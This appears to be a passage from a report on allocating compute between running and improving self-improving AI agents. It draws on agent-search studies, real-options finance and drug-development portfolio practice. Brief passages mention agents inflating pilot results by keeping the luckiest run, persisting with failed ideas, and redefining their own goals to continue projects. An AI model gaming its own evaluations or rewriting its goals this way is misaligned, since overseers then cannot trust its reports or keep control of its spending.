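The low correlations matter more than either number when dividing a compute budget, because pursuing only the improvements that raise today's score will sometimes mean abandoning the lines of work that would have done best. However, waiting to see how an improvement's descendants perform takes compute, and a short project may not have enough.

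#### Making the improvement procedure editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent can rewrite its tools but not the fixed procedure that turns test logs into ideas for changes. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the assigned work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. People still set the tests and the rule for choosing parent agents.

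The researchers ran each method five times and reported medians. On Polyglot, 80 rounds raised the score from 8.4% to 26.7%, similar to the original system. In a separate set of 100-round runs, hyperagents learned to predict whether conferences accepted papers and to design reward functions for a simulated robot. Without human customization, they did about as well as a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had customized for these two tasks. Hyperagents scored 0.710 on paper review and 0.372 on robot rewards, compared with 0.590 and 0.348 for the customized system, and neither difference was statistically significant.

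In the experiment most directly relevant to early investment, the researchers froze meta agents from those 100-round runs and gave them 50 rounds to build a grader for mathematical olympiad solutions, a task none of them had seen before.

| What came from the earlier runs | Improvement in grading accuracy after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
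| Both | 0.630 |

The earlier work had produced a better improver, whose skill carried over to a new domain. Among other things, the meta agents had added a record of past scores and a memory of what had gone wrong. The untrained task agent scored zero only because it didn't put its answers in the required format, so the 0.620 is somewhat less impressive than it looks. Still, the original meta agent usually couldn't fix even the formatting in 50 rounds.

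The advantage nearly vanished when the researchers let the meta agents keep changing for 200 rounds. Those with earlier experience reached 0.640, and those starting from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could be chance. Early investment seems to have bought speed rather than a higher final level. Whether that is worth 100 rounds of compute depends on how many new problems follow. One new problem takes 150 rounds in total with the earlier investment, and ten take 600, compared with up to 2,000 for starting from scratch each time. (The real saving is probably smaller, since runs from scratch may level off well before round 200.)

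#### Cutting the cost of testing changes

In these systems, proposing a change costs far less than testing it. Fu and colleagues found that writing a new version of the agent cost about $0.12, while testing it on 50 Polyglot tasks cost $6.00. Their system, SIFT, released in September 2026, uses a language model as a cheap first filter.

The judge reads the full code of the new agent and one existing agent, and predicts which will do better. Each comparison costs about $0.044, and a new agent goes through at most ten. SIFT turns the wins and losses into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each agent i a strength θᵢ and sets the chance that i beats j at θᵢ/(θᵢ + θⱼ). The search builds on agents that rank well with the judge and on the tests. It tests the most promising agents first and writes further versions without waiting for the results.

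SIFT raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 35.1% with OpenAI's o3-mini doing the coding. The reported cost is about $150 in the paper's text and $87 in a table. Three more runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%, all above the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7%. The search reached 29.8% without the judge. The judge in the best run was a much stronger model than o3-mini, so some of the gain came from outside the agent.

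SIFT also shows that test scores can mislead during a search. On Terminal-Bench, the agent with the best search score solved 28.1% of the full benchmark when the researchers tested it three more times, slightly less than the starting agent's 29.2%. The judge's favorite had scored a little lower in the search but solved 36.7%. Test scores are noisy, so the agent with the highest of many scores may just have been lucky.

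### What the comparisons held equal

None of these experiments let the original agent use the search's entire budget on its assigned tasks. Most of them compare one way of improving an agent with another. The control runs for the Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents had the same number of rounds as the full systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine and SIFT beat their predecessors with less compute, which is stronger evidence than a win with equal compute but doesn't show that either search was worth running. Bilevel Autoresearch comes closest to testing the search against the original agent, since its inner loop is the old method and had nearly the same compute.

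In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared their own system with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, giving each the same starting agent and 200 test attempts. On Polyglot, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score from 50.8% to 77.9%, while their system, which lets agents learn from other agents' attempts at the same task, reached 93.2%. Even this carefully matched comparison did not test whether the starting agent would have done as well if the 200 attempts and the compute used for edits had gone to giving it more tries. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues ran that kind of test on Terminal-Bench, repeated tries did better.

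Good comparisons of improvement procedures are also scarce. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found 26 studies that claim to have made a better procedure, but only four of them applied the earlier and later procedures to the same starting system with the same budget. To show compounding, a study would have to repeat that test over several generations and find that the gains grow.

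#### How much later work pays for the search

The break-even rule for a single improvement gives a rough estimate of how much later work it takes to recover the cost of a search. If solved tasks count as output and an attempt costs the same before and after the improvement, SIFT's rise from 14.2% to 35.1% makes m about 2.5. A $150 search then pays for itself after about $100 of later work. At the same m, the Darwin Gödel Machine's $22,000 run would need about $15,000.

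Both figures are probably too low. The Darwin Gödel Machine learned to make several attempts at a task and choose among them, which uses more compute per task. Its starting agent was also deliberately simple, so anyone who already has a good agent should expect a smaller m.

*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) used a more demanding baseline, comparing the cost of AI-designed agents with that of human-designed ones and counting the cost of the design process. On two datasets, the AI-designed agents became cheaper only after more than 15,000 examples. On the others, the gains never justified the cost, regardless of the number of examples.

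#### Whether the gains carry over

Early investment is most useful when the gains carry over to work that differs from the tests that guided the search, since few projects repeat the same benchmark. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's original test, gains carried over between benchmarks. An agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as an agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The gain was smaller in the other direction, where evolving on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score from 20.0% to 24.5%.

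Later tests were less encouraging. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) reran both Gödel machines in November 2026 with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They evolved the two systems on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs, and then tested them on two other benchmarks. The scores below are averages over three runs.

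| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Search time | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | none | none |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 hours | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 hours | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 hours | $8 |

The two Gödel machines gained more than 26 points on the benchmark that guided them and almost nothing on the others. In only one run each with a second model, both gained 6 points on SWE-bench Verified, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine also gained 8 on Polyglot. Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the opposite direction, where the agent that the Huxley-Gödel Machine developed on Polyglot scored 13.3% on SWE-bench Pro, below the starting agent's 16.7%.

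ELITE, Ren and colleagues' own system, never runs its candidates on benchmark tasks during the search. It writes seven separate changes to the same parent, reads the resulting code, and merges the changes that seem to fit together, checking only that the result still works. It nearly matched the other systems on Pro and did better than them on the other benchmarks. Since none of its gain on Pro can come from tuning to those tasks, the starting agent probably had general faults that mattered most on Pro. When the researchers instead had the search test the seven changes and pick the best, the score on Pro rose to 91.7% in a single run, but the scores on the other two benchmarks fell below ELITE's. Choosing changes by testing them on a narrow set of tasks can therefore raise the score on those tasks while making later work worse.

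Improvements seem to survive a change of model better than a change of task. The Darwin Gödel Machine evolved its SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the later Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved code solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original code. Liu and colleagues moved a Huxley-Gödel agent to two DeepSeek models, and the average score rose from 47.5% to 65.0%. This supports early investment, because a new model doesn't necessarily make earlier work on the agent's code obsolete.

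The falling cost of searching for improvements weakens the case for investing early. The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run cost more than $22,000 in 2025, and the rerun in November 2026 cost about $45, though with a different model and on fewer tasks. The growth model leaves this out because it keeps g constant. If the same improvement will soon take a small fraction of the compute, an agent with useful production runs to do now may gain more by delaying the search.

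## The case for paying for improvement in stages, as real options

An agent deciding whether to run its current method or develop a better one can usually start with a small trial, then use the result to decide whether to develop the new method, postpone it or drop it. This flexibility is a real option, which is the right, without the obligation, to continue, expand, delay or abandon a project once more is known. People who favor spending compute in stages argue that this right is valuable in itself. An agent that leaves it out of its calculations will reject some improvements that deserve a trial and commit too early to others.

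### What the freedom to wait is worth

The idea of real options comes from corporate finance. Stewart Myers coined the term in 1977, according to *Real Options Analysis*, a critical review of the valuation methods. He divided a company's market value into the value of the capacity it already has and the value of its options to buy more later (McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, 2004).

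Investors usually judge an investment by its net present value. They add up the expected cash flows, discounting each for the time until it arrives, subtract the cost, and go ahead if the result is positive. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) shows how this method can go wrong. In its example, a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10% interest, the expected sales are worth $1,100, so building today has a net present value of $300.

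A firm that waits a year can see whether the price has risen and build only if it has. Half the time it pays $800 for a factory worth $1,650, and half the time it builds nothing. The average gain of $425, discounted by a year, is worth $386 today. Waiting is therefore worth $86 more than building now, even though the firm loses the first year's sale.

This holds only if the firm can't get its money back after building and can still build later. If the choice is now or never, it should build now and take the $300. It should also build now if the factory costs less than $642, because the lost sale then outweighs the benefit of avoiding a bad investment. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty*, made such examples standard. The EA Forum reproduces a version with every amount doubled, in which the freedom to delay is worth $173.

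### How far the benefit must exceed the cost

In most real projects the uncertainty doesn't end after a year. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, asked when to pay a fixed cost I for a project whose value V keeps changing. They assumed that V follows geometric Brownian motion, which means that it drifts at a steady rate while random percentage changes push it up or down. The investor can wait indefinitely. The best policy is to invest the first time V reaches a threshold V*, which in Pindyck's notation is

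V* = I · β/(β − 1),

where

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √([(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²).

Here r is the risk-free interest rate, and σ is the volatility of V, meaning the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes. The payout rate δ is the yearly income, as a share of V, that the investor misses by not yet owning the project. If δ is positive, β exceeds 1 and V* exceeds I.

In the textbook case, r and δ are both 4% and σ is 20%. This makes r − δ zero and 2r/σ² = 0.08/0.04 = 2, so β = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2) = 2 and V* = 2I. The investor should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. The table shows why for a project that costs 100. Below the threshold, the option is worth (V* − I)(V/V*)^β.

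| Value of the project | Gain from investing now | Value of keeping the option |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 25 |
| 150 | 50 | 56 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 |

For an automated researcher, the investment I would be the compute needed to develop a method, and V would be the extra output from using it. The payout rate would be the share of that value lost in each year of delay. A rate of 4%, which might suit an apartment building, is far too low for a research method. If a method will stay useful for about two years, a year's delay loses something like half its value, and a payout rate of 50% gives much lower thresholds.

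| Payout rate | Volatility | Threshold, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10% | 1.42 |
| 4% | 20% | 2.00 |
| 4% | 40% | 3.73 |
| 50% | 20% | 1.04 |
| 50% | 40% | 1.17 |
| 50% | 80% | 1.67 |

The rule of waiting until an improvement is worth twice its cost probably doesn't apply in a fast-moving field, unless the value of improvements there is extremely volatile.

### News that arrives by itself and news that costs compute

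The threshold formula applies when information arrives whether or not anyone invests. But much of the uncertainty about research methods can be resolved only by spending compute to try them. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) gives a small example of each kind of uncertainty.

In one example, a project pays $3.20 and costs $3 today, but next period the cost will be either $2 or $4, with equal probability. Investing now gains $0.20, while waiting and investing only if the cost falls gains $0.60 on average.

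In the other example, a project pays $2.80 when completed, and its first phase costs $1. Half the time, the first phase completes the project. Otherwise, the project needs a second phase costing $4. The expected total cost is $3, so the ordinary calculation gives a loss of $0.20. But the firm can stop if the first phase doesn't complete the project, so its expected gain is $1.40 (half of $2.80) minus $1, or $0.40. It should start now, since it would learn nothing by waiting.

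AI research involves both kinds. The cost of searching for a better agent changes even when a particular lab does nothing, as the rerun of the Darwin Gödel Machine for about $45 suggests. But a lab has to pay to find out whether a new search procedure helps with its own problems.

#### When a better model may be coming

A new base model could make today's improvement obsolete, which is often a reason to wait. Suppose rewriting an agent's code takes 100 units of compute and adds 20 units of output a month over the next year. A new model will arrive in a month, with an even chance of making the rewrite useless. Rewriting now yields either 240 or 20 units, for an average gain of 30 after subtracting the compute used. If the agent waits and rewrites the code only if doing so will still be useful, it has an even chance of gaining 120 units over the remaining 11 months or gaining nothing, for an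 average of 60.

The answer changes if no release is scheduled and there is a small, constant chance each month that a new model will make the rewrite useless. The agent then loses 20 units a month by waiting and learns nothing new about the future. McDonald and Siegel found the same effect when they let V drop suddenly to zero, as it might if a competitor released a better product. A higher chance of such a drop lowers the threshold for investing. Obsolescence is therefore a good reason to wait only when news about it is due soon. It also matters less for improvements to an agent's code than one might expect, since the Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved code kept its advantage on a later model.

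#### When only spending brings news

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked out a rule for projects that reveal their worth as the money goes in. The sponsor pays for one stage at a time, can stop at any point, and receives the benefit only after the last stage. Let C be the expected cost of finishing, μ the current estimate of the benefit, and s the standard deviation of that estimate. Roberts and Weitzman assume that the benefit has a normal distribution and that s shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost. The sponsor should then continue as long as

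C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ], where Y ~ N(0, s²).

The right-hand side is the average of all draws above μ from a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation s.

With a remaining cost of 100, an all-or-nothing decision requires an expected benefit of at least 100. Under the stage-by-stage rule, an expected benefit of about 79 is enough if s is 50, and about 30 is enough if s is 100. If s is 125, the sponsor should continue even when the expected benefit is close to zero, because the next stages might reveal a very good outcome and the sponsor can limit the loss by stopping. Similarly, an oil company might pay for a seismic test of a field where it expects drilling to lose money.

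Uncertainty that time will resolve raises the expected return needed to justify investing, while uncertainty that only spending will resolve lowers it. For an untested research method, this usually favors a small early trial.

### A pilot worked through

Suppose an agent has 1,000 GPU-hours, and each hour spent running the current method yields one unit of output. A new method has a 25% chance of multiplying output by 1.8 and otherwise adds nothing. A pilot takes 20 hours, and full development takes another 150.

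If the agent commits to both steps at the outset, 830 hours remain for production. Average output per hour is 0.25 × 1.8 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.2, for a total of 996, which is slightly less than the agent would produce by never investing.

Suppose the pilot is always accurate and the agent acts on its result. A quarter of the time, the agent develops the method and produces 830 × 1.8 = 1,494 units. The rest of the time, it stops after the pilot and produces 980. The average is 1,108.5 units, which is 112.5 more than from committing at once. This gain comes entirely from saving 150 hours of development in three cases out of four.

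Real pilots sometimes give wrong results, so the next table assumes that a pilot gives a positive result for 80% of methods that work and 20% of methods that don't.

| Outcome | Probability | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The method works and the pilot is positive | 20% | 1,494 |
| The method works but the pilot is negative | 5% | 980 |
| The method fails but the pilot is positive | 15% | 830 |
| The method fails and the pilot is negative | 60% | 980 |

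Expected output is about 1,060, so even this imperfect pilot is worth its 20 hours. But if the false-positive rate rises to 80%, expected output falls to 993. The pilot's result is then uninformative, because it is positive 80% of the time whether or not the method works.

| Plan | Expected output |
|---|---|
| Never invest | 1,000 |
| Commit to the pilot and development at once | 996 |
| Follow a perfect pilot | 1,108.5 |
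| Follow a pilot with 20% false positives | 1,060 |
| Follow a pilot with 80% false positives | 993 |

The figure of 996 assumes that development can't begin without the pilot. If it can, committing at once leaves 850 hours for production and yields 1,020, which is harder for the pilot to beat. A pilot that detects 80% of working methods then beats immediate commitment only if its false-positive rate is below about 56%. Agents that score their own pilots can raise that rate, for instance by keeping the luckiest of several runs.

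Staging also makes this improvement worth attempting with a smaller budget. Without a pilot, the budget must exceed 900 hours. The imperfect pilot lowers that minimum to about 623 hours, and a perfect one would lower it to about 458. A pilot might therefore be worth running even when too little work remains to justify attempting the improvement without one.

A less obvious danger of committing compute in stages is that a project that wasn't worth starting can become worth finishing, even though the agent has learned nothing in its favor. Suppose the agent has run the uninformative pilot and has 980 hours left. If it stops, it produces 980 units. If it goes ahead with development, it expects 996. *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes* (Adner, 2007) describes rational escalation after sunk costs, of which this is a simple example. Each decision is correct, but a sponsor who approves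 many small first steps without checking what the pilots can reveal may end up supporting projects that it would have rejected as a whole.

### Where the finance fits badly

The pilot example needs only a few probabilities and some arithmetic. Applying the threshold formula to AI research is harder.

Labs can often reassign compute, which complicates the real-options argument. McDonald and Siegel point out that waiting has no value if the investor can always recover the cost. A lab can't recover GPU-hours it has already used, but it can move the processors to other work, as OpenAI did within a week when it restricted work on Astra. Setting aside a cluster for method improvement is therefore much less of a commitment than building a factory. This weakens the case for waiting until an improvement is worth far more than the compute it takes, but strengthens the case for staging, because the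 hours saved by stopping early can go straight into production runs.

Another difficulty is that the asset has no market price. The standard derivation values an option by matching it with traded assets whose prices move exactly with V. Pindyck notes that no such assets may exist for a product unlike any existing one, and the same is surely true of a lab's internal search code. The lab can still work backward from the possible outcomes, as in the pilot example, but it has to choose its own discount rate without a general theory of which rate is right. The choice of rate hardly matters for a project of a few days, but it could matter for a research program lasting several years.

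Volatility also has to be guessed because a new method, unlike a share, has no price history from which to estimate it. With a payout rate of 50%, guessing a volatility of 80% instead of 20% raises the threshold from 1.04 to 1.67 times the cost, enough to reverse many decisions. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, consider four of the six inputs to an option's value especially hard to specify for strategic projects: the value of the asset, the cost of acquiring it, the time until the option expires and the volatility.

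The formula also assumes that the option never expires, but a fixed compute budget runs out. McDonald and Siegel acknowledge that an option with a known end date is worth less, and that its value typically can't be solved for exactly. Near the end of a budget, the agent gains little by waiting for new information.

None of these works describes a research agent that uses option values to divide its compute. Agents already use staging. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, gives each new agent a short test before a longer one. But such systems don't calculate the value of the option to stop. Hay and colleagues' rule for when to stop running simulations comes closer.

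### What rivals do to the value of waiting

Waiting is less attractive when a competitor may act first. In Pindyck's model, the payout rate δ can represent competitors entering the market, so more competition raises δ and lowers the threshold for investing.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes this to an extreme. Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of human cognitive work. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is safe and creates value V, of which the player that deploys second gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player D. The payoffs are

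leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But the leader expects a gain only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which rises with D. Tan calls the gap between these thresholds the "suicide region."

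For example, suppose I is 10, π is 80%, S is zero and D is 100. Leading is better than following once V exceeds 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only when V exceeds 37.5. When V is 20, the leader expects to lose 14 and the follower expects to lose 20, so each player prefers to lead. If D doubles to 200, the threshold for a positive expected payoff rises to 62.5, while the threshold for preferring to lead stays at 12.5.

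This result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the player holds back. If one player's restraint led the other to hold back too, each would get zero, which is better than losing 14. Tan's thresholds also come from comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment. They don't include the value of the option to wait, which Tan leaves to later research.

Only part of the argument applies to dividing a compute budget. A failed search procedure mostly wastes its owner's compute, so there is no shared loss to cancel out. Rivalry can still make a lab invest earlier, though Tan cites work by Weeds from 2002 showing that two competitors may both hold back if volatility and technical risk are high enough. Having a rival also gives a lab no reason to continue with a method after a pilot has shown that it doesn't work, because dropping it frees compute that the lab can use to compete.

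### Projects that never quite fail

All the benefit of the pilot in the example comes from stopping when the result is bad. Adner and Levinthal argue that organizations often won't stop, because failure is harder to establish in a research project than with a financial option. A research team can influence its own results, whereas someone who holds an option on a share can't improve the company. The team also has no equivalent of a share price to look up, and it can usually ask for more time because its project has no fixed expiry date.

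A failed test shows only that one version of an idea didn't work with the time and money available, so another version might still work. The team can change the technical approach or find another use for what it has built, and each possible change gives it a reason to continue. Managers whose careers depend on one project are also more likely to see promise in it than executives who oversee many. At one technology company, people spoke of a "death row" of projects that the company had formally recognized as needing to end but that kept getting reprieves.

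A valuation that assumes a project will stop can be far off if the project continues. Suppose that the perfect pilot gives a negative result, but the agent still spends 150 hours developing the method and another 150 on a redefined version that also fails. Only 680 hours of production remain in those cases, and the plan's expected output falls from 1,108.5 to 883.5, much less than if the agent had never run the pilot.

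Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to fix a project's goals, milestones and deadline in advance, much as drug companies do at their stage gates. They acknowledge that a team held to its original goal may have to abandon something valuable it discovered along the way. They conclude that real options suit well-defined investments, such as a foreign factory, better than open-ended development of new technology.

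In one of several published replies to this objection, McGrath and colleagues argue that abandonment is only one form of flexibility, since a company can also expand a project, shrink it, delay it or redirect it. In their view, a company that holds to strict criteria set at the start ignores what the team learns later, and expensive failures usually come from poor project management. They describe a team that planned a large investment in Bluetooth services, assuming millions of devices would be in use within three years. On McGrath's advice, the team switched to a series of small steps, beginning with customers who would pay to solve an existing problem. The company later folded the project into another business and closed the separate venture, which was easier because the company had invested less money in it.

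Kogut and Kulatilaka reply in *Real options pricing and organizations* (2004) that organizations develop rules of thumb to counter such biases. Adner and Levinthal object in a rejoinder, *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), that the replies treat the problem as one of implementation. Better management may help a company stop projects on time, but it doesn't remove the conflict between stopping efficiently and following up unexpected discoveries.

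Evidence from companies gives staging some support. *Real Options Logic Revisited*, a study of product innovation, found that companies that invested in sequence had higher sales of new products. Starting with a small commitment and moving resources between projects had no direct effects. These are correlations, and better-run companies may be more likely to invest in sequence. McGrath and colleagues cite a less favorable study, in which companies that expanded internationally did not limit their losses in the way options theory predicts. Twenty years after the original exchange, Chintakananda, McIntyre and Tong (2024), in *Real Options*, still describe the strategic value and appropriate use of real options as unsettled.

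Automated agents should be easier to stop than managers in one respect, because people can set a compute limit in code that the agents can't edit. But agents also persist with poor ideas, as Cai and colleagues' long runs showed, and an agent that can rewrite its own goals could redefine a failed project as easily as a manager could.

Strict gates carry the opposite risk. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine experiments, an agent's current score was a poor predictor of its descendants' success, so a gate based on such scores could involve the tradeoff that Adner and Levinthal describe.

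One compromise is to let an agent redefine a failed project but make the new version compete for compute as a new proposal. McGrath and colleagues list several practices that would help, including a public spending limit and separate responsibility for starting and evaluating a project. In the pilot example, the agent has 980 hours left after a negative result. Suppose a redefined version needs 150 hours and would again multiply output by 1.8 if it succeeds. It is worth funding without another pilot only if its chance of success is above about 23%. If that version fails too, the next one needs a chance above about 28%, because fewer hours remain to benefit from it.

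## What drug-development portfolios teach about choosing and stopping projects

Drug companies have funded research in stages for decades, knowing that most of their projects will fail. They have records of how often projects fail at each stage, how much the failures cost and what came of them afterward. No comparable public record seems to exist for attempts to improve AI research methods, so the drug industry is probably the best source of evidence on how portfolios of risky projects turn out. Applying its methods to compute is an extrapolation, and some methods carry over better than others.

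### From the laboratory to approval

Drug development starts with discovery, where researchers look for compounds that might act on a disease. In preclinical research, they test the promising ones in cell cultures and animals. Three phases of human trials follow. Phase I mainly checks safety, Phase II gives the first evidence of whether the drug works in patients, and Phase III tests it on a large scale. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then decides whether to approve the drug.

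*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) analyzed 10,954 development programs from 2014 to 2023, each pairing one drug with one disease.

| Stage | Success rate | Programs left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% | 473 |
| Phase II | 28.0% | 132 |
| Phase III | 55.0% | 73 |
| Regulatory review | 91.8% | 67 |

The overall success rate of 6.7% is down from 10.4% in an analysis published in 2014. The Phase I success rate changed most, falling from over 75% in 2006–2008 to below 40% in 2021–2023. Chancellor attributes this partly to companies looking for signs of effectiveness earlier and dropping weak drugs before the expensive trials. But if earlier stopping were removing the right drugs, success rates in later phases should have risen, and they fell too.

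The figures also depend on what counts as a project. By Chancellor's method, a drug that fails against four diseases and works against a fifth has a 20% success rate. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) counts each active ingredient once. At 18 large companies between 2006 and 2022, the rate from Phase I to a first approval averaged 14.3%, with companies ranging from 8.1% (AbbVie) to 22.8% (Amgen). AbbVie owns Humira, which has brought in nearly $200 billion, so a company with a low success rate can still make very large profits. An AI lab would have to decide whether a search procedure that helps with one kind of problem out of five counts as one success, or as one success and four failures.

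### Valuing a project that will probably fail

Risk-adjusted net present value (rNPV) is a way to put such odds into a valuation. It weights each cash flow by the probability that the project gets far enough for it to occur:

rNPV = Σ Pₜ · CFₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here CFₜ is the cash flow in year t, Pₜ is the probability of reaching it, and r is the discount rate.

This example uses Chancellor's success rates with invented costs. A drug is ready for a Phase II trial costing $40 million. Phase III would cost $150 million two years from now, and approval six years from now would be worth $1.5 billion in later profits. The discount rate is 10%.

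| Cash flow | Year | Amount, $ million | Chance of reaching it | Weighted and discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase II trial | 0 | −40 | 100% | −40.0 |
| Phase III trial | 2 | −150 | 28% | −34.7 |
| Profits after approval | 6 | 1,500 | 14.1% | 119.7 |
| rNPV | | | | 45.0 |

The project is worth $45 million even though it has an 86% chance of failing. If the company counted the full cost of Phase III, as though it had to run that trial even if Phase II failed, it would calculate a loss of $44 million. So rNPV already includes the benefit of stopping after a failed trial, as did the pilot example in the case for staged spending. It doesn't include the value of being able to stop for other reasons, such as a rival developing a better drug.

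The probabilities already account for the risk of failure, so the discount rate shouldn't add a margin for it. At a 25% discount rate, the same project would show a loss of $11 million. For an AI project that lasts a few days, discounting hardly matters, and the result depends almost entirely on the stage probabilities.

Merck went further in the early 1990s. Judy Lewent, its chief financial officer, told *Harvard Business Review* in 1994 that the company had used the Black-Scholes formula, which prices options on shares, to judge a deal for a small biotech company's technology. The deal gave Merck the right to develop products later without obliging it to. Merck estimated the volatility the formula requires from typical biotech shares and concluded the option was worth much more than the initial payment.

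In 2001, Edward Bowman and Gary Moskowitz used this case in *Real Options Analysis and Strategic Decision Making* to discuss how hard it is to fit a standard option formula to a strategic investment. Black-Scholes assumes a price that moves continuously, but a drug's value jumps when trial results arrive. In the rNPV example, success in Phase II would raise the project's value to $367 million, and failure would reduce it to nothing. The value of a new research method is likely to jump in the same way when its test results arrive, which is a reason to work through the outcomes stage by stage.

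### Gates, stopping rules and portfolio reviews

At a stage gate, a company decides whether to give a project its next round of funding. It sets the criteria beforehand, typically in a target product profile, which lists the effectiveness, safety and market benchmarks the drug must meet. Setting them early matters because, as Adner and Levinthal warned, a team that has already seen its results can usually find a reason to continue.

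Averaging criteria can also hide a serious failure on one of them. *Clinically Anchored GPCR Drug Discovery* (2026) proposes a scoring tool for drugs that act on a large family of cell receptors. Reviewers score a program 0, 1 or 2 on each of five axes with different weights, for a maximum of 100 points. A program with at least 75 points advances, one with 60 to 74 advances conditionally, and one with fewer stops for rework. But a zero on any of three critical axes stops the program whatever its total. A program with top marks on four axes and a zero on a critical axis worth 20 points would score 80 and still stop. An AI lab could use a similar rule to stop work on a search procedure that does well on every measure except performance on unseen problems.

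A project can pass its gate and still lose its funding at a portfolio review, where a company compares its projects. A project worth $60 million that needs $100 million now is less attractive than two worth $45 million each that need $40 million each. Companies also drop drugs that might well work, and Chancellor names lack of market potential as a leading reason for ending projects.

Drug companies have no standard way to divide money among the stages of development. Schuhmacher and colleagues found that Boehringer Ingelheim ran about three Phase I trials for every Phase III trial, while Sanofi ran one Phase I trial for every two Phase III trials. They suggest that companies with many Phase I trials test many compounds and advance only a few, while companies with fewer Phase I trials test a few drugs against many diseases. The two companies had almost the same success rate, at 13.6% and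 13.3%.

### What each success costs

Each success has to cover the cost of the projects that failed along the way. To calculate the total, divide each stage's cost by the product of the success rates from that stage onward, then add the results. With three stages, this gives

cost per success = c₁/(p₁p₂p₃) + c₂/(p₂p₃) + c₃/p₃,

where c is the cost of a stage and p its success rate. IQVIA, which sells data and research services to drug companies, uses a version of this measure in *Enhancing the Efficiency of Pharmaceutical R&D*. Its version also includes the cost of tying up capital until approval.

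The formula works equally well for compute. In the table below, screening an idea for a better method takes 5 units, a pilot takes 20 and full development takes 150.

| Success rates at the three stages | Overall success | Screening | Pilots | Full development | Compute per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 40%, 50% | 5% | 100 | 100 | 300 | 500 |
| 12.5%, 40%, 100% | 5% | 100 | 50 | 150 | 300 |
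| 12.5%, 40%, 50% | 2.5% | 200 | 100 | 300 | 600 |

In each of the first two rows, one idea in 20 succeeds. To get one method that works, the lab in the first row has to run five pilots and fully develop two methods. In the second row, it runs two and a half pilots on average and fully develops one method. Each success takes 40% less compute in the second row because failures happen earlier, before the ideas have used much compute.

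In the third row, screening is as strict as in the second but rejects good ideas as often as bad ones, so the lab uses more compute per success than it would have with the looser screening. A low pass rate at the first gate is therefore useful only if later pass rates rise as a result. The drug industry's record since 2006 resembles the third row, although a shift toward harder diseases could have produced the same pattern.

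IQVIA finds that raising success rates in the middle and late stages usually reduces the cost per approval more than any other improvement. In the first row, for example, raising the last success rate by a fifth, from 50% to 60%, saves 83 units per success, while raising the first by the same proportion, from 25% to 30%, saves only 17.

### AstraZeneca's "5R" reform

AstraZeneca made the best-known attempt to raise these rates. According to BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018), the company brought more compounds into late-stage development than the industry average in 2005–2010, but they failed at a higher rate. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) reviewed the company's small-molecule (conventional chemical) drug projects from those years and set out five criteria for future projects: the right target, tissue, safety, patient and commercial potential. A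 sixth factor was the right culture, in which teams look for the truth about a project instead of defending it.

The share of AstraZeneca's candidates that made it from preclinical work to the end of Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. PharmaTimes' *What goes up…* gives the industry average as 6%. Chancellor thinks it is no coincidence that AstraZeneca later won many approvals.

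It is hard to tell how much of the rise came from the five criteria. *Six decades of evidence* (2026), a reply in a debate about animal testing, points out that the company was changing many things at once, including how it validated targets, modeled doses, chose patients and assessed safety. BioCentury notes that the data cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, so they don't show whether the approach works for novel biology.

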